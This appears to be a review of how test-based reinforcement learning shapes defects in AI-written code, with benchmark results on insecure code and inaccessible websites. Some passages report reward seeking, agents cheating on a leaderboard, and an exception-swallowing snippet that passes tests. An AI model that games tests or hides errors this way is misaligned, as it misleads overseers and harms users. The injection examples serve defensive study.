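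Models trained with hints that were correct at least half the time ended up following almost every wrong hint. With hints that were correct 10% or 25% of the time, or with no hints, the effect stayed near zero. A likely reason is that the questions had four options, so a hint that is right half the time beats guessing, which is right 25% of the time. The reward did not depend on the hints, but following them was a good way for a weak model to earn it.

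Reinforcement learning might similarly strengthen a coding agent's habit of following the surrounding code if doing so usually helps to pass tests, including in repositories that build every query by joining strings. However, Soubki and colleagues did not test code, and a larger model that can solve the task unaided has less to gain from copying.

Their paper also gives a general formula, the Price equation from evolutionary biology. For a fixed property of the output, such as whether a program contains a joined query, the change in its frequency after an update equals the covariance between whether an output has the property and the factor by which the update multiplied that output's probability. In the first numerical case above, training multiplies the probability of passing programs by 2.375 and that of failing programs by 0.083. The covariance is −0.11, which matches the 11-point fall.

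The measured changes in hint-following stayed close to the formula's values, with a final difference of less than 0.033 in every condition. But the formula is an identity that holds for any update, so the match mainly shows that the researchers estimated the quantities well. Soubki and colleagues describe the formula as accounting for changes that have already happened. Predicting a change would require knowing in advance which properties will correlate with reward as training proceeds.

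*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The researchers checked it on several training set-ups and models. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, led to the same hypothesis about variety.

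The framework is mainly about misaligned behaviour, so applying it to ordinary coding defects is an extrapolation. If it does apply, the defects to watch are those that help the model earn reward in many kinds of program. Hiding errors can help in almost any program, while building a query by joining strings matters only in programs that use a database.

### Shortcuts that help a program pass

Suppose the sign-up function should also send a confirmation email, and the test server has no mail service. A plain call to the mail function raises an exception, and the test fails. This version passes:

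```python
    try:
        send_confirmation(email)
    except Exception:
        pass
```

It also hides every later mail failure from the people who run the site. New users wait for a message that never comes, and the logs contain no explanation.

Swallowing exceptions does affect the reward, because it changes the score on any task where the hidden error would have failed a test. Suppose that 10% of the model's programs swallow exceptions, and that 80% of those pass, compared with about 36% of the others. The overall pass rate is again 40%. When training raises the pass rate to 95%, the share of programs that swallow exceptions nearly doubles under the ideal formula, from 10% to 19%. If the habit then spreads to tasks where no exception was likely, tests on those tasks will not discourage it.

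Better tests can remove the advantage. The snippet would score 0 on a test that simulates a mail failure and checks whether the program reports it.

### A reward for brevity

Some developers also lower the reward when the model uses more computing. Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, did this when it trained SWE-2. In Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026), the reward for an attempt is 1 for success or 0 for failure, minus a multiple of the computing it used. The multiple depends on how much effort the user has asked the model to make.

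Two passing programs can then earn different rewards. If the careful version takes more tokens to write, or if the agent spends extra steps checking it, the penalty on tokens and steps lowers its reward. Suppose the careful version earns 0.1 less than the careless one. In the ideal case, with b at 0.3, the careless version's share of passing programs rises from 50% to 58%. With b at 0.1, which means a weaker penalty for moving away from the starting model, it rises to 73%.

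GRPO's division by the standard deviation can magnify small differences further. Imagine that all eight sign-up forms pass, and that four of them leave out the email label and score 0.03 more for being cheaper. Under tests alone, there would be no update. With the cost penalty, the four forms without the label get +1 and the other four get −1, which are the same values that a group of four passes and four failures would produce. The better the model becomes at passing tests, the more of its training comes from whatever else is in the reward. (Not every variant of GRPO divides by the standard deviation, and SWE-2's method differs in other ways too.)

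Rewarding shorter code doesn't always favour the defect. A parameterised query is about as short as one built by joining strings, and a length penalty may discourage needless code that is hard to maintain. Leaving length out of the reward doesn't make training neutral on length either. Kadam cites work that found a bias in GRPO towards longer responses, especially incorrect ones, though nobody had directly studied how this bias affects code quality.

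### Comparing the same model before and after training

The size and even the direction of the effect are therefore uncertain. The most direct evidence would come from measuring the defects in one model's code before and after training it on tests alone. Researchers seldom collect the necessary data. Of the 628 studies in Kadam's review, only 70 measured any aspect of quality other than the one they set out to improve.

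Cognition built SWE-2 by applying more reinforcement learning to Kimi K3, an open model with 2.8 trillion parameters, so the two models allow an indirect before-and-after comparison. Kimi K3 scored 44.2% and SWE-2 scored 50.0% on FrontierCode 1.1 Main, a benchmark of whether a change is good enough for a project's maintainers to merge. The gain carried over to the harder FrontierCode 2.0, released the month after SWE-2, where Kimi K3 scored 17.7% and SWE-2 scored 23.9%.

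This is weak evidence about unrewarded defects. Kimi K3 had already been through extensive reinforcement learning for coding, so it isn't a clean starting point. Cognition also added tasks that train the model to follow instructions and repeatedly tightened its checks on whether an attempt had succeeded, so the reward may have started to measure some defects it previously missed. Cognition also makes both the resulting model and the benchmark.

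The ideal case also predicts a higher score even when training does not change the mix of passing programs. In the first numerical case, programs that pass and lack the defect rise from 20% to 47.5% of the output, while the defect remains in half of the passing code. SWE-2 gained 4.5 to 5.8 points on three other coding benchmarks, so it may simply have solved more tasks. Separating the two explanations would require the defect rate among the solutions that already worked.

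Even that figure can be misleading if it pools different tasks. Suppose that on an easy task 80% of programs pass and 20% of those have the defect, while on a hard task 10% pass and 80% of those have it. Across both tasks, 27% of passing programs are defective. Training that follows the ideal formula, with the same b as before, raises the pass rates to 99% and 76%. The defective share of all passing programs rises to 46%, although the share within each task has not changed. A before-and-after study should therefore compare results task by task.

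A study of such a defect should also include measurements taken during training, not only at the start and end. In a second experiment, Soubki and colleagues followed 15 internal features of a model with 2 billion parameters as it trained on mathematical word problems. Features associated with correct answers at the start generally became stronger, and those associated with wrong answers generally became weaker. Most of this change happened within the first three to five of 20 updates, but the model's accuracy kept improving after that.

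Such a study could use Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after its reinforcement learning on checkable answers. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tested whether that training had made the model care about pleasing its grader, and did not find the effect that Apollo Research and OpenAI had found in another model. Someone could run an analyzer over code from the same two versions. The result would cover only one modest model, whose training was not limited to code.

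Comparing successive commercial models cannot isolate the effect of reinforcement learning on tests, because the models also differ in size, training data and fine-tuning. The published comparisons also disagree. Kadam cites data from Sonar, a vendor of code analyzers, in which a newer model passed more tests but had more severe bugs. But in Kadam's own tests of thirteen current models, the more capable ones wrote more secure and more maintainable code.

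### Working code that a maintainer would reject

There is better evidence that patches can pass tests and still fall short of what a project will accept. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) cites experiments by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in which models that scored well on test-based benchmarks often produced patches that human maintainers wouldn't accept. Cognition's FrontierCode benchmark tries to measure directly whether maintainers would accept a patch. Open-source maintainers wrote its tasks and grading criteria, and spent more than 40 hours on each task.

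Some criteria are blockers, meaning that a maintainer would refuse a change that failed any of them. Blockers include tests of behaviour, performance, and whether the change touches files it should leave alone. A solution that fails any blocker scores 0. Otherwise, it gets a weighted score for the criteria it meets, including minor ones such as readability.

Lu and colleagues describe a task in which the model must add a function, `LOG_WARNING`, and use it for every warning in a C++ project. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the function for the first line of a long warning and wrote the remaining lines straight to the error stream. The user sees the same message either way, so a test of the output passes. But if a maintainer later changes `LOG_WARNING` to write to a file, only the first line will go to the file, a defect the maintainers made a blocker.

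When Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) launched in October, Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest at 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra at 42.8% and Grok 4.7 at 28.6%. Anthropic reported 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November. Since no solution can score above 100%, at least 45.5% of Opus 5.5's solutions must have cleared the blockers, and probably more did. The score doesn't mean that maintainers would merge 45.5% of the changes.

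The gap between these scores and the 97% on SWE-bench Verified doesn't measure the rate of hidden defects. FrontierCode's tasks are harder and its requests are deliberately brief, so many solutions may fail because they don't work. Some of the added criteria also concern function, such as whether a model that fixes a bug in one place also fixes it in a parallel piece of code. Someone could write ordinary tests for that. The benchmark shows that current models often fall short of maintainers' standards, and the `LOG_WARNING` case shows that tests of behaviour can't detect some of the shortfall. It is hard to say how much without separate figures for each type of blocker.

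### Human approval as the reward

If a maintainer's approval, or a program that imitates it, replaced the tests, the `LOG_WARNING` defect would lower the score. But for a defect that reviewers never notice, the derivation at the start of this section still applies, with "approved" in place of "passes", so the defect's share of the approved code stays the same.

Reviewers who catch only some cases can still make the defect less common. Suppose they spot a joined query 30% of the time and reject the program when they do. A working program with a joined query then gets an average reward of 0.7, compared with 1 for a working program with a placeholder. In the ideal case, with b at 0.3, the joined query's share of working programs falls from 50% to 27%. Discarding the rejected programs without training would lower it only to 41%. Training reduces the share further because it lowers the probability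 of all joined queries, including those that a reviewer would have missed.

This depends on reviewers missing defects more or less at random. If they always catch a joined query in an obvious place and always miss it inside a helper function, training moves the defect into the helper function. Training on approval can also reinforce the wrong things. Kadam cites research on training from human preferences in which much of the gain in reward came from longer responses.

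FrontierCode shows that maintainers can approve defective code. Cognition audited the solutions that projects had merged, and in 80% of the tasks in version 2.0, the reference solution differs from the merged one. During an automated audit, an AI agent found a security vulnerability in one project's merged code, which Cognition reported to the maintainers. People who knew that code well had approved it, so a reward based on their approval would have given the vulnerable version the maximum score.

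The amount of expert work required is a further obstacle. The first version of FrontierCode had 150 tasks, each requiring more than 40 hours of expert work, for a total of over 6,000 hours. Reinforcement learning typically needs many more tasks. Once the criteria exist, software can apply them to any number of solutions, partly by having a language model judge the code. But training would then reward the model for finding solutions that the judge wrongly accepts. FrontierCode checks for this weakness by trying to earn a passing score with deliberately bad solutions, but a long training run would repeat that search on a far larger scale.

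## Insecure code that passes its tests

*Asleep at the Keyboard?* (Pearce, Ahmad et al., 2021) was the first systematic study of how secure GitHub Copilot's suggestions were. It appeared in August 2021, two months after Copilot's first release. The researchers gave Copilot 89 unfinished programs, mostly in Python or C, that each stopped where a naive completion could introduce a known weakness. Copilot suggested up to 25 completions for each, and about 40% of the 1,689 resulting programs were vulnerable. In three Python programs that needed a database query, 33 of the 57 usable completions allowed SQL injection.

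The 40% rate comes from risky cases that the researchers picked, not everyday programming, and it varies a good deal with the tasks and the model. *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies* (Soltanian Fard Jahromi, Tahir and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 replication that found vulnerabilities in about 27% of Copilot's programs. The studies listed in *Guiding AI to Fix Its Own Flaws* (Yan, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) found rates from 40% to 76%.

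Pearce and colleagues did not check whether the programs worked. If the task was to delete a record and Copilot's code updated one instead, the program could still count as secure. A program that does nothing is also secure, so a security score alone is not very informative. Later benchmarks therefore include functional and security tests for each task and report the joint pass rate, which is the share of tasks for which the code passes both.

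### Why later benchmarks attack the running program

The 2021 study relied mostly on CodeQL, a static analyzer, and the researchers read the code themselves where CodeQL could not assess it. A static analyzer recognises patterns in source code, so it can flag harmless code and miss an unfamiliar flaw. Tests that only search the source file for a keyword or an error message are worse, because a coding agent could pass them by adding a comment. In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) collected ready-made security tests for published vulnerabilities and found that many were of this kind.

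They rewrote the tests so that each one attacks the program from outside and checks how it responds. They then ran each test on a decoy, which they made by pasting every line of the official fix into the vulnerable program as a comment. The decoy behaves exactly like the vulnerable program, so any security test it passes must be matching text in the source code.

Even a program's output during an attack can fail to show whether the program is secure. *DUALGAUGE* (Patir, Guo and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of two programs that return the same empty result when someone requests a forbidden file. One rejects the path. The other tries to open the file and fails, and would presumably have returned a file it could read. The paper's testing system, DualGauge, records which statements run during the attack, and a language model uses that record to judge whether the attack succeeded. The model's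 verdicts agreed well with human labels overall, but less well on the few SQL injection cases.

An attack can reveal only the flaws that its author thought of. A pass means that those particular attacks failed.

### The Last Secure Code Benchmark

Wu and colleagues at Alibaba and the National University of Singapore built their benchmark from 150 real vulnerabilities in seven programming languages. Of these, 115 have public CVE entries. Five security experts adapted the other 35 from Java code at their own companies.

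For each vulnerability, the benchmark removes the code that contained it and asks an agent to write that code again. It does this at three scopes, for a total of 450 tasks. Function tasks remove the functions that the fix changed (an average of 155 lines), file tasks remove the whole files (1,782 lines), and repository tasks remove a larger part of the source tree (4,120 lines).

Each specification describes what the code must do and does not mention security. Qwen3.8-Max, one of the models in the study, drafted the specifications without seeing the fixes. A second agent that could see the fixes removed anything that revealed a fix or required the original flaw, and the experts then did the same. The coding agent cannot see the tests, the project's history or the internet. In every task, the original vulnerable code passes the functional tests and fails the security tests, and the fixed code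 passes both.

Each of six models made one attempt at every task:

| Model | Functional pass rate | Joint pass rate | Secure share of working code | Vulnerabilities avoided at all three scopes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 91.1% | 25.1% | 27.6% | 12.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.1% | 24.7% | 27.7% | 8.0% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% | 22.0% | 24.6% | 8.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.1% | 21.3% | 24.5% | 7.3% |
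| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6% | 18.0% | 24.5% | 6.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 91.3% | 16.4% | 18.0% | 2.0% |

(The last column counts only vulnerabilities for which the code also worked at all three scopes.)

Claude Fable 5 produced 410 working programs, of which 113 were secure and 297 were not. A test-based reward would give all 410 the same score. Across the six models, 76% of the working programs were vulnerable.

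This rate does not apply to ordinary code, because every task involves a place where programmers had already made a serious mistake, and for the public vulnerabilities Wu and colleagues deliberately favoured large fixes in large projects. Still, most of the vulnerable programs passed the hidden functional tests, even though people who knew about the vulnerability had written those tests.

### A mount command written two ways

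In one of the file tasks, the agent must rewrite `MountService.java`, the class that a Java platform uses to attach storage. The specification is 322 lines long. It requires the service to run the system's `mount` command with stored values, such as the source and target paths, and leaves open how to start the command. In simplified form, the six models chose between these two ways:

```java
// One string, which a shell interprets
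new ProcessBuilder("sh", "-c",
    "mount -t " + type + " -o " + options + " " + source + " " + target);

// A list of arguments, with no shell
new ProcessBuilder("mount", "-t", type, "-o", options, source, target);
```

With ordinary paths, both versions do the same thing and pass all 12 functional tests. The security tests store a path such as `/data; echo MARKER`. A shell treats the semicolon as the end of a command, so the version with the single string also runs `echo`, which an attacker would replace with something more harmful. In the version with the list, `mount` receives the whole text as one path, and nothing else runs. The repair, as with the joined query in the sign-up form, is to pass the command and the values separately.

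Qwen3.8-Max and Kimi K3 wrote the string, and the other four models wrote the list. Claude Fable 5's output included an unprompted note that a list would stop stored values from injecting commands. All six models had the same specification, which didn't mention the risk, so the outcome depended on what each model writes by default.

### How the attempts failed

The security experts read 20 failed attempts by each model, 120 in all, and found that each model had its own typical way of failing.

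Kimi K3 left out any defence that the specification did not spell out. In one task, it rebuilt a service that imports settings from an uploaded archive of YAML configuration files. It wrote 33 checks of its own and fixed a bug that affected corrupt archives, but none of the checks tried a malicious archive. It read the files with the YAML library's default loader, which creates any Java object that a file names. The hidden attacks used this to write files on the server and to contact another machine. The program passed all 14 functional tests and failed all four security tests. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used the library's safe loader and passed all the tests.

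Those two models more often failed by reproducing the project's original code from memory, including the vulnerability. In a task from libheif, an image library, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a function that, like the original, takes the first item of a list without checking whether the list is empty, so the program crashes on malformed images. The other five models included a check. This pattern is consistent with Jahanshahi and Mockus's finding that flawed versions stay in the training data after projects have fixed them. However, the audit did not establish that the model had seen the original code in training, and the surrounding code may also have led it to the same mistake.

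Wu and colleagues suggest that surrounding code has this effect. GPT-5.6 Sol's joint pass rate was 20.0% when it filled in single functions and 30.7% when it rebuilt a larger part of the project and could design the checks itself. But in their figures, three of the six models had a lower joint rate on repository tasks than on function tasks, though they write that the rate holds steady or rises with scope for every model. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's fell from 22.7% to 16.0%. The explanation may fit only some models.

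DeepSeek-V4-Pro often wrote validation functions that did not validate anything, and GLM-5.3 wrote checks that the program never called. These defects are probably harder to catch in review than a missing check, because a reviewer who skims the code sees a function with a reassuring name.

In some tasks all six models made the same mistake. For example, Syft, a tool that lists the components of a piece of software, has a configuration section with the password for a signing key. Each model labelled the password field the same way as the neighbouring settings, so Syft printed the password in its detailed logs and in the reports its users publish. Following a project's conventions is usually good practice, but here it caused the leak. No model's working notes mentioned that the value was a password.

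#### Local checks and unstated policies

The joint pass rate varied more by type of weakness than by model. It was 34% for memory-handling errors, 35% for operating-system command injection, and 5% for code injection, where a program runs a user's text as code. Only three of 126 attempts succeeded for server-side request forgery, in which an attacker makes a server fetch something it should not, and only one of 144 succeeded for exposure of sensitive information.

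A programmer can often prevent a memory error with a check on the line in question. But deciding that a server should read files from only one folder requires knowing how people will use the server and who might abuse it. The specifications deliberately left out such policies. In a task from LocalAI, a program for running AI models, the specification asked for a function that reads the file at a given address, and all six models wrote one that reads any file on the server. The benchmark has no human results, so it is unclear whether a human contractor with the same specification would have done better.

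SQL injection had a joint pass rate of only 19%, even though it is a well-known weakness. The hard cases are probably subtler than the sign-up form. For example, a placeholder can stand for a value but not for the name of the column to sort by, so a program that lets users choose the column needs a different defence.

#### One sentence about security

Wu and colleagues also reran four of the models with one sentence added to each task, asking for code that was secure as well as functional. GPT-5.6 Sol's joint pass rate rose from 24.7% to 46.2%, while its functional rate fell by only 1.5 points. The joint pass rate rose by 16 points for Qwen3.8-Max, 17 for GLM-5.3 and one for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

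So GPT-5.6 Sol could already have written secure code for many of the tasks it failed. A test-based reward would not close this kind of gap. Wu and colleagues suspect that the current focus on training agents to pass tests is responsible, but they compared finished models and did not vary the training. Even with the reminder, the model still failed more than half of the tasks. Results for request forgery and information exposure hardly improved, presumably because a general reminder about security does not specify which files or fields are private.

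### Defences that cover only some attacks

Generated code can also include a defense against a danger that is inadequate. DualGauge's benchmark has 307 tasks, each described only in ordinary language and paired with several functional and several security tests. GPT-5 did best of the ten models that Patir and colleagues tested directly. In Python, it passed 73% of the individual security tests, but it passed all the security tests for only 34.5% of tasks. Its joint pass rate for functional and security tests was 14.8%.

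The researchers then read a sample of failures. In nine of the ten cases that involved dangerous input, the program contained a guard, such as a length limit or a list of forbidden words, but the guard did not stop the attack. A typical weak guard deletes `../` from a file name to keep users inside a folder. Given `....//`, it deletes the `../` in the middle, and the remaining characters form another `../`.

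Ten cases are too few for a reliable percentage, but they suggest that code reviews and rewards should be based on whether a program withstands the attack, rather than whether it validates its input.

Patir and colleagues' figures also show that functional tests reveal little about security. Among GPT-5's Python programs, 38% of those that worked passed every security test, compared with 32% of those that did not work.

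### Why the rates are not comparable

Two other benchmarks measure both function and security. BaxBench has models write 28 complete web services in each of 14 frameworks, then runs attacks against the running services. One of the services is a calculator. A program that passes the visitor's text to Python's `eval` function correctly returns 5 for `3 + 4 - 2`, but it also runs any Python code a visitor sends.

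SusVibes takes features from existing Python projects in which a programmer had once introduced a vulnerability. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, removed each feature and had agents rewrite it. Claude 4 Sonnet, running in the SWE-agent framework, had the highest functional pass rate, at 57.0%, and a joint rate of 11.8%. One of its solutions checks passwords for Django, a web framework. It returns immediately if an account has no usable password, which is correct, but the fast response lets an attacker work out which usernames exist.

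| Benchmark | Tasks | What the model writes | How the benchmark judges security |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaxBench | 392 | A web service, from a description | Attacks on the running service |
| SusVibes | 186 | A feature of an existing Python project | The project's own tests for the fix, some revised by hand |
| DualGauge | 307 | A program, from a description alone | A language model's reading of what ran during an attack |
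| Last Secure Code Benchmark | 450 | A function, file or source tree in an existing project | Attacks on the running program |

The same model can score quite differently on two of these benchmarks. According to Hyrax (2026), the security company Endor Labs ran Claude Fable 5 on a 200-task version of SusVibes in June 2026 and found a functional rate of 59.8% and a joint rate of 19.0%. On the Last Secure Code Benchmark, the rates are 91.1% and 25.1%. Both rates make SusVibes look harder, but a larger share of the working code is secure on SusVibes (32%) than on the other benchmark (28%).

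The instructions also differ. Zhao and colleagues included a general security reminder in their standard prompt, whereas the main results of Wu and colleagues come from prompts without one. When Zhao and colleagues named the exact type of weakness to avoid, the joint rate rose only from 11.8% to 15.1%, far less than GPT-5.6 Sol gained from a single sentence. The models, tasks and starting prompts all differ, so it is hard to say which accounts for the contrast.

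Security tests can also be too strict. Wu and colleagues found that one of the Django tests in SusVibes checks whether the program calls a particular protective function, so a solution that achieved the same protection in another way could fail. Zhao and colleagues reviewed all their security tests by hand to reduce this problem.

The scoring method also has a large effect on results. In *The Security Decisions Claude Code and Codex Make*, Ong and Vikati (2026) had two coding agents build ordinary web applications and then ran 33 attacks on them. Amplifying, which published the study, reports that the agents met 85% and 83% of the security requirements in the main group of tests. These figures count each requirement separately. A program with an independent 84% chance of meeting each of five requirements would meet all five only 42% of the time. Scores depended more on the web framework than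 on the agent, with 92–96% for FastAPI and 73–75% for Next.js.

Even on a single benchmark, the score for the same run can change between versions. Endor Labs' *Is AI coding safe?* gives a joint rate of 17.3% for a run of the Codex agent with GPT-5.4 dated 18 March 2026, while a later version of the same leaderboard gives 21.8%. In *Recall, not reasoning*, Endor Labs explains that it had found scoring errors and new ways in which agents cheated. The large gap between functional and joint rates remained after the corrections.

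### Whether stronger models will solve the problem

Models improve quickly, and the systems that Wu and colleagues tested already have successors. If the security of the code they write improves too, these results will soon be out of date.

Claude Fable 5 already passes the functional tests on 91.1% of the tasks, so passing more of them alone would raise its joint rate only slightly. If it passed them all and the secure share of its working code stayed at 27.6%, its joint rate would be 27.6%, only 2.5 points higher than now. A larger gain would require more of its working code to be secure.

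A model's functional rate is a poor predictor of the share of its completed tasks that are secure. Kimi K3 has the highest functional rate of the six models and the lowest joint rate, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro completes far fewer tasks than GLM-5.3 but secures the same share of them. Endor Labs' *Agent Security League*, a leaderboard based on SusVibes, lists GPT-5.5 in two agents. It had a functional rate of 84.9% and a joint rate of 24.0% in Cursor, compared with 62.6% and 22.4% in Codex. Although the functional rates differ by 22 points, the difference in joint rates is less than two points, which is within the range of chance for a test of this size.

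Newer models have not consistently written more secure code than older ones from the same developer. Zhao and colleagues compared Gemini 3 Pro with Gemini 2.5 Pro in three agent frameworks, and the newer model had the higher joint rate in each, mostly because it solved more tasks. On tasks that all the models in the study could solve, its code was secure 21% of the time, compared with 30% for the older model. But this comparison rests on very few cases, because Gemini 2.5 Pro solved fewer than 40 tasks in each framework. IT Brief UK's *OpenAI AI models lead secure code generation as rivals stagnate* (2025) reported results from a different test of 80 tasks by Veracode, another security company. GPT-5 Mini scored 72% and the larger GPT-5 scored 70%, while other developers' new models had improved little or not at all. Because the gain appeared at one developer, and in its small model as much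 as in its large one, it looks more like the result of a training decision than of general capability.

There is also evidence that security rises with capability, including Kadam's tests of thirteen models, mentioned earlier. GPT-5's joint rate on DualGauge's Python tasks was nearly three times that of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, although neither larger size nor longer reasoning reliably raised the rate within model families. Endor Labs' *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* reports that Claude Fable 5.1, the successor to Fable 5, leads the company's leaderboard on both function and security.

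The Java tasks in the Last Secure Code Benchmark provide perhaps the best support. They come from companies' own code, so a model is less likely to have seen the original or its fix. Claude Fable 5 had a joint rate of 34% on these 105 tasks, and none of the other five models exceeded 18%. The reminder experiment is consistent with these results. Three of the models improved a great deal when asked for secure code, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the weakest at completing the tasks, barely changed.

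Stronger models will probably write secure code more often and improve most when someone asks for it. The evidence does not suggest that they will close the gap soon if training rewards only function. No model secured 252 of the 450 tasks, and the failures are concentrated in unstated policies.

### Whether people write the same flaws

Programmers wrote nearly all of these vulnerabilities before coding assistants reproduced them. The Last Secure Code Benchmark and SusVibes include only tasks whose original code fails the security tests. This selection gives the original programmers a joint pass rate of zero, so Claude Fable 5's 25.1% looks like an improvement by comparison.

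That comparison is unfair to people because it leaves out the code they got right the first time, as do the studies of bugs and their fixes. These benchmarks can show that a model's working code is often insecure, but not whether it is less secure than a person's.

Three studies compared the security of code produced with and without AI, and their results disagree. *Security of LLM-generated Code* (Morkonda, Selim and Assal, 2026) summarises them. Asare and colleagues found that generated code was about as secure as code by human developers, with small differences between types of vulnerability. Sandoval and colleagues gave some programmers an AI assistant and found no significant difference in security between their code and that of programmers who worked without one. Perry and colleagues ran a similar experiment and found that people with an assistant were more likely to write insecure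 code. The participants were also more confident in the security of the assistant's code than in the security of their own.

The tasks may explain part of the disagreement. Sandoval and colleagues studied low-level C programming with pointers and arrays, and their result may not carry over to web applications or other languages. All three studies also examined early assistants, which suggested short pieces of code to someone writing the program. People who ask a coding agent for a whole feature may never read the code, so their knowledge of security is less likely to help. A better comparison would give experienced programmers and current agents the same specifications, for features chosen without regard to who had failed at them before.

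Even if assistants introduced vulnerabilities at the same rate as human programmers, they could still do more harm. A team that used an assistant to produce three times as much code would ship three times as many vulnerabilities. The flaws in generated code may also be more alike. All six models wrote the same unsafe file-reading code for LocalAI, and an attacker who learns to exploit a model's recurring mistake in one project can look for it in every other project that used the model.

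## Accessibility failures in generated websites

A security hole does harm once somebody exploits it. An accessibility failure shuts people out from the day the page goes live, while everyone else sees a page that works. Suppose that each item on a shopping list has a button with a picture of a bin:

```html
<li>Flour <button onclick="removeItem(7)"><svg>...</svg></button></li>
<li>Eggs <button onclick="removeItem(8)"><svg>...</svg></button></li>
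```

A sighted user can click the bin button for flour and see the item disappear. Many blind users rely on a screen reader, a program that reads the page aloud. When they press Tab to move between controls, they hear "button", then "button" again, because the code gives neither button a name. A test that clicks the first button and checks that the flour has gone will still pass. Adding `aria-label="Remove flour"` would name the first button. This attribute is part of ARIA, a set of attributes that describe parts of a page to screen readers and similar software.

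Low contrast excludes a different group, mainly people with low vision. WCAG success criterion 1.4.3 (Level AA, the middle level) measures it with a ratio:

contrast = (L1 + 0.05) / (L2 + 0.05)

The contrast ratio between two colours is (L1 + 0.05) / (L2 + 0.05), where L1 is the luminance of the lighter colour and L2 that of the darker one, on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white. Black on white has a ratio of 21. Ordinary text needs at least 4.5, and large text needs at least 3. On a white background, the grey `#767676` passes for ordinary text at 4.54, the almost identical `#777777` fails at 4.48, and the paler `#999999` reaches only 2.85. Functional tests read the text from the page's code, so its colour doesn't affect the result.

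### One million home pages

WebAIM, a non-profit based at Utah State University, scans the home pages of the million most popular websites every February with its own checker, WAVE. The 2026 scan detected at least one WCAG failure on 95.9% of them, up from 94.8% the year before (Ott, *This, Still Not for Everyone*, 2026). The average number of errors per page rose from 51 to 56.1 (WebAIM, *Tolerating Inaccessibility*, 2026).

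Most of the errors are basic. *Websites got less accessible in 2026 as AI sped up the build* (News Wire, 2026) reports low-contrast text on 83.9% of the pages, images without alternative text (which screen readers read in place of the picture) on 53.1%, form fields without labels on 51% and links without text on 46.3%. Online shops do no better. *State of Ecommerce Accessibility 2026* (Davies, 2026) used a different checker and found a failure on 96% of 59,400 product pages.

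These scans cover finished pages, whereas coding models learn largely from source files in repositories, so the rates in the training data may differ. Gullo (2026), in *AI Is Breaking the Web Faster Than It's Fixing It*, argues that a model trained on the average of the web will reproduce that average. Although the average page has a failure, WebAIM (2025) detected errors on only 4.1% of page elements in the previous year's scan. If a model had an independent 4.1% chance of getting each element wrong, only 1.5% of its 100-element pages would have no errors. A model can therefore write mostly accessible elements and still produce hardly any accessible pages. Some elements also have much higher error rates than the average, such as form inputs, 34.2% of which had no proper label.

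WebAIM, quoted by News Wire, says the 2026 increase likely reflects broader shifts that include third-party frameworks and AI-assisted coding. The scan does not record who or what wrote each page, so its data can't confirm this explanation. Ott suggests that a statistician would call the change normal variation. Sampling error is far too small to explain the 1.1-point rise, since it is only about 0.02 percentage points for a million pages. But the list of popular sites changes from year to year and pages keep getting more complex, which could also have contributed to the rise.

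The timing also doesn't fit the AI explanation especially well. Errors per page fell from 56.8 in 2024 to 51 in 2025, when many programmers were already using assistants, and the 2026 figure is roughly the same as in 2024. The failure rate was also 95.9% in 2024, although Gullo writes that the latest rise wiped out six years of progress.

### Ninety websites built by coding agents

A more direct approach is to have agents build websites and then check them. Huq, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vibe Coding Produce Accessible Websites*, did this for three projects. Catalog is a site for browsing courses and their materials, Planner lets people write recipes and plan meals, and Travel shows a trip's itinerary and expenses in interactive charts. The prompts, of 225 to 680 words, described the features and left the implementation to the agent. ("Vibe coding" means building software by prompting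 alone, often without reading the code.)

The researchers tested 22 configurations, which combined three agents (Codex, Claude Code and OpenCode), four models (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max) and several settings for how much the model reasons. Each configuration built all three projects once, and four built them two more times, for a total of 90 sites.

Many accessibility failures appear only after somebody opens a menor starts filling in a form, so a scan of the first page would miss them. For each site, Huq and colleagues had a model write a script that performed a list of tasks, such as creating a recipe and adding it to the week's plan. The script saved snapshots of the page at several points, and three checkers (axe-core, IBM's Equal Access Accessibility Checker and QualWeb) examined every snapshot. The researchers merged the findings, counting an element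 once even if more than one checker flagged it.

All 90 sites had accessibility violations. On average, each site had 80.43 elements with at least one violation, with a range from 2 to 425, and violated 3.61 WCAG criteria. The table shows the eight criteria that the sites violated most often. The last column gives the average among the sites that violated each criterion.

| WCAG criterion | Typical failure | Sites, out of 90 | Elements affected |
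|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast (Minimum) | Text too faint against its background | 90 | 62.7 |
| Name, Role, Value | A control with no name that software can read | 58 | 14.9 |
| Info and Relationships | Structure that is visible but missing from the code | 37 | 5.4 |
| Label in Name | A name in the code that differs from the visible label | 36 | 8.7 |
| Language of Page | No language declared | 29 | 1.0 |
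| Keyboard | An area that only a mouse can reach or scroll | 22 | 1.3 |
| Non-text Content | A chart or image without alternative text | 21 | 7.0 |
| Target Size (Minimum) | Buttons too small or too close together | 13 | 10.0 |

Contrast failures account for most of the violations but probably not most of the underlying mistakes, because agents usually define a colour once and reuse it in captions, table headings and navigation. A single grey that is slightly too pale can produce 60 violations, and changing one line would remove them all.

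The other failures depended more on what the site had to do. In 27 of the 30 Planner sites, some form fields had no reliable name or label, and 25 of the 30 Travel sites had defects in their charts. One Catalog site had a button that showed "EpochHistory, in context" on the screen but was named "Go to course catalog" in the code. People who use voice control say the words they see, which might not activate this button.

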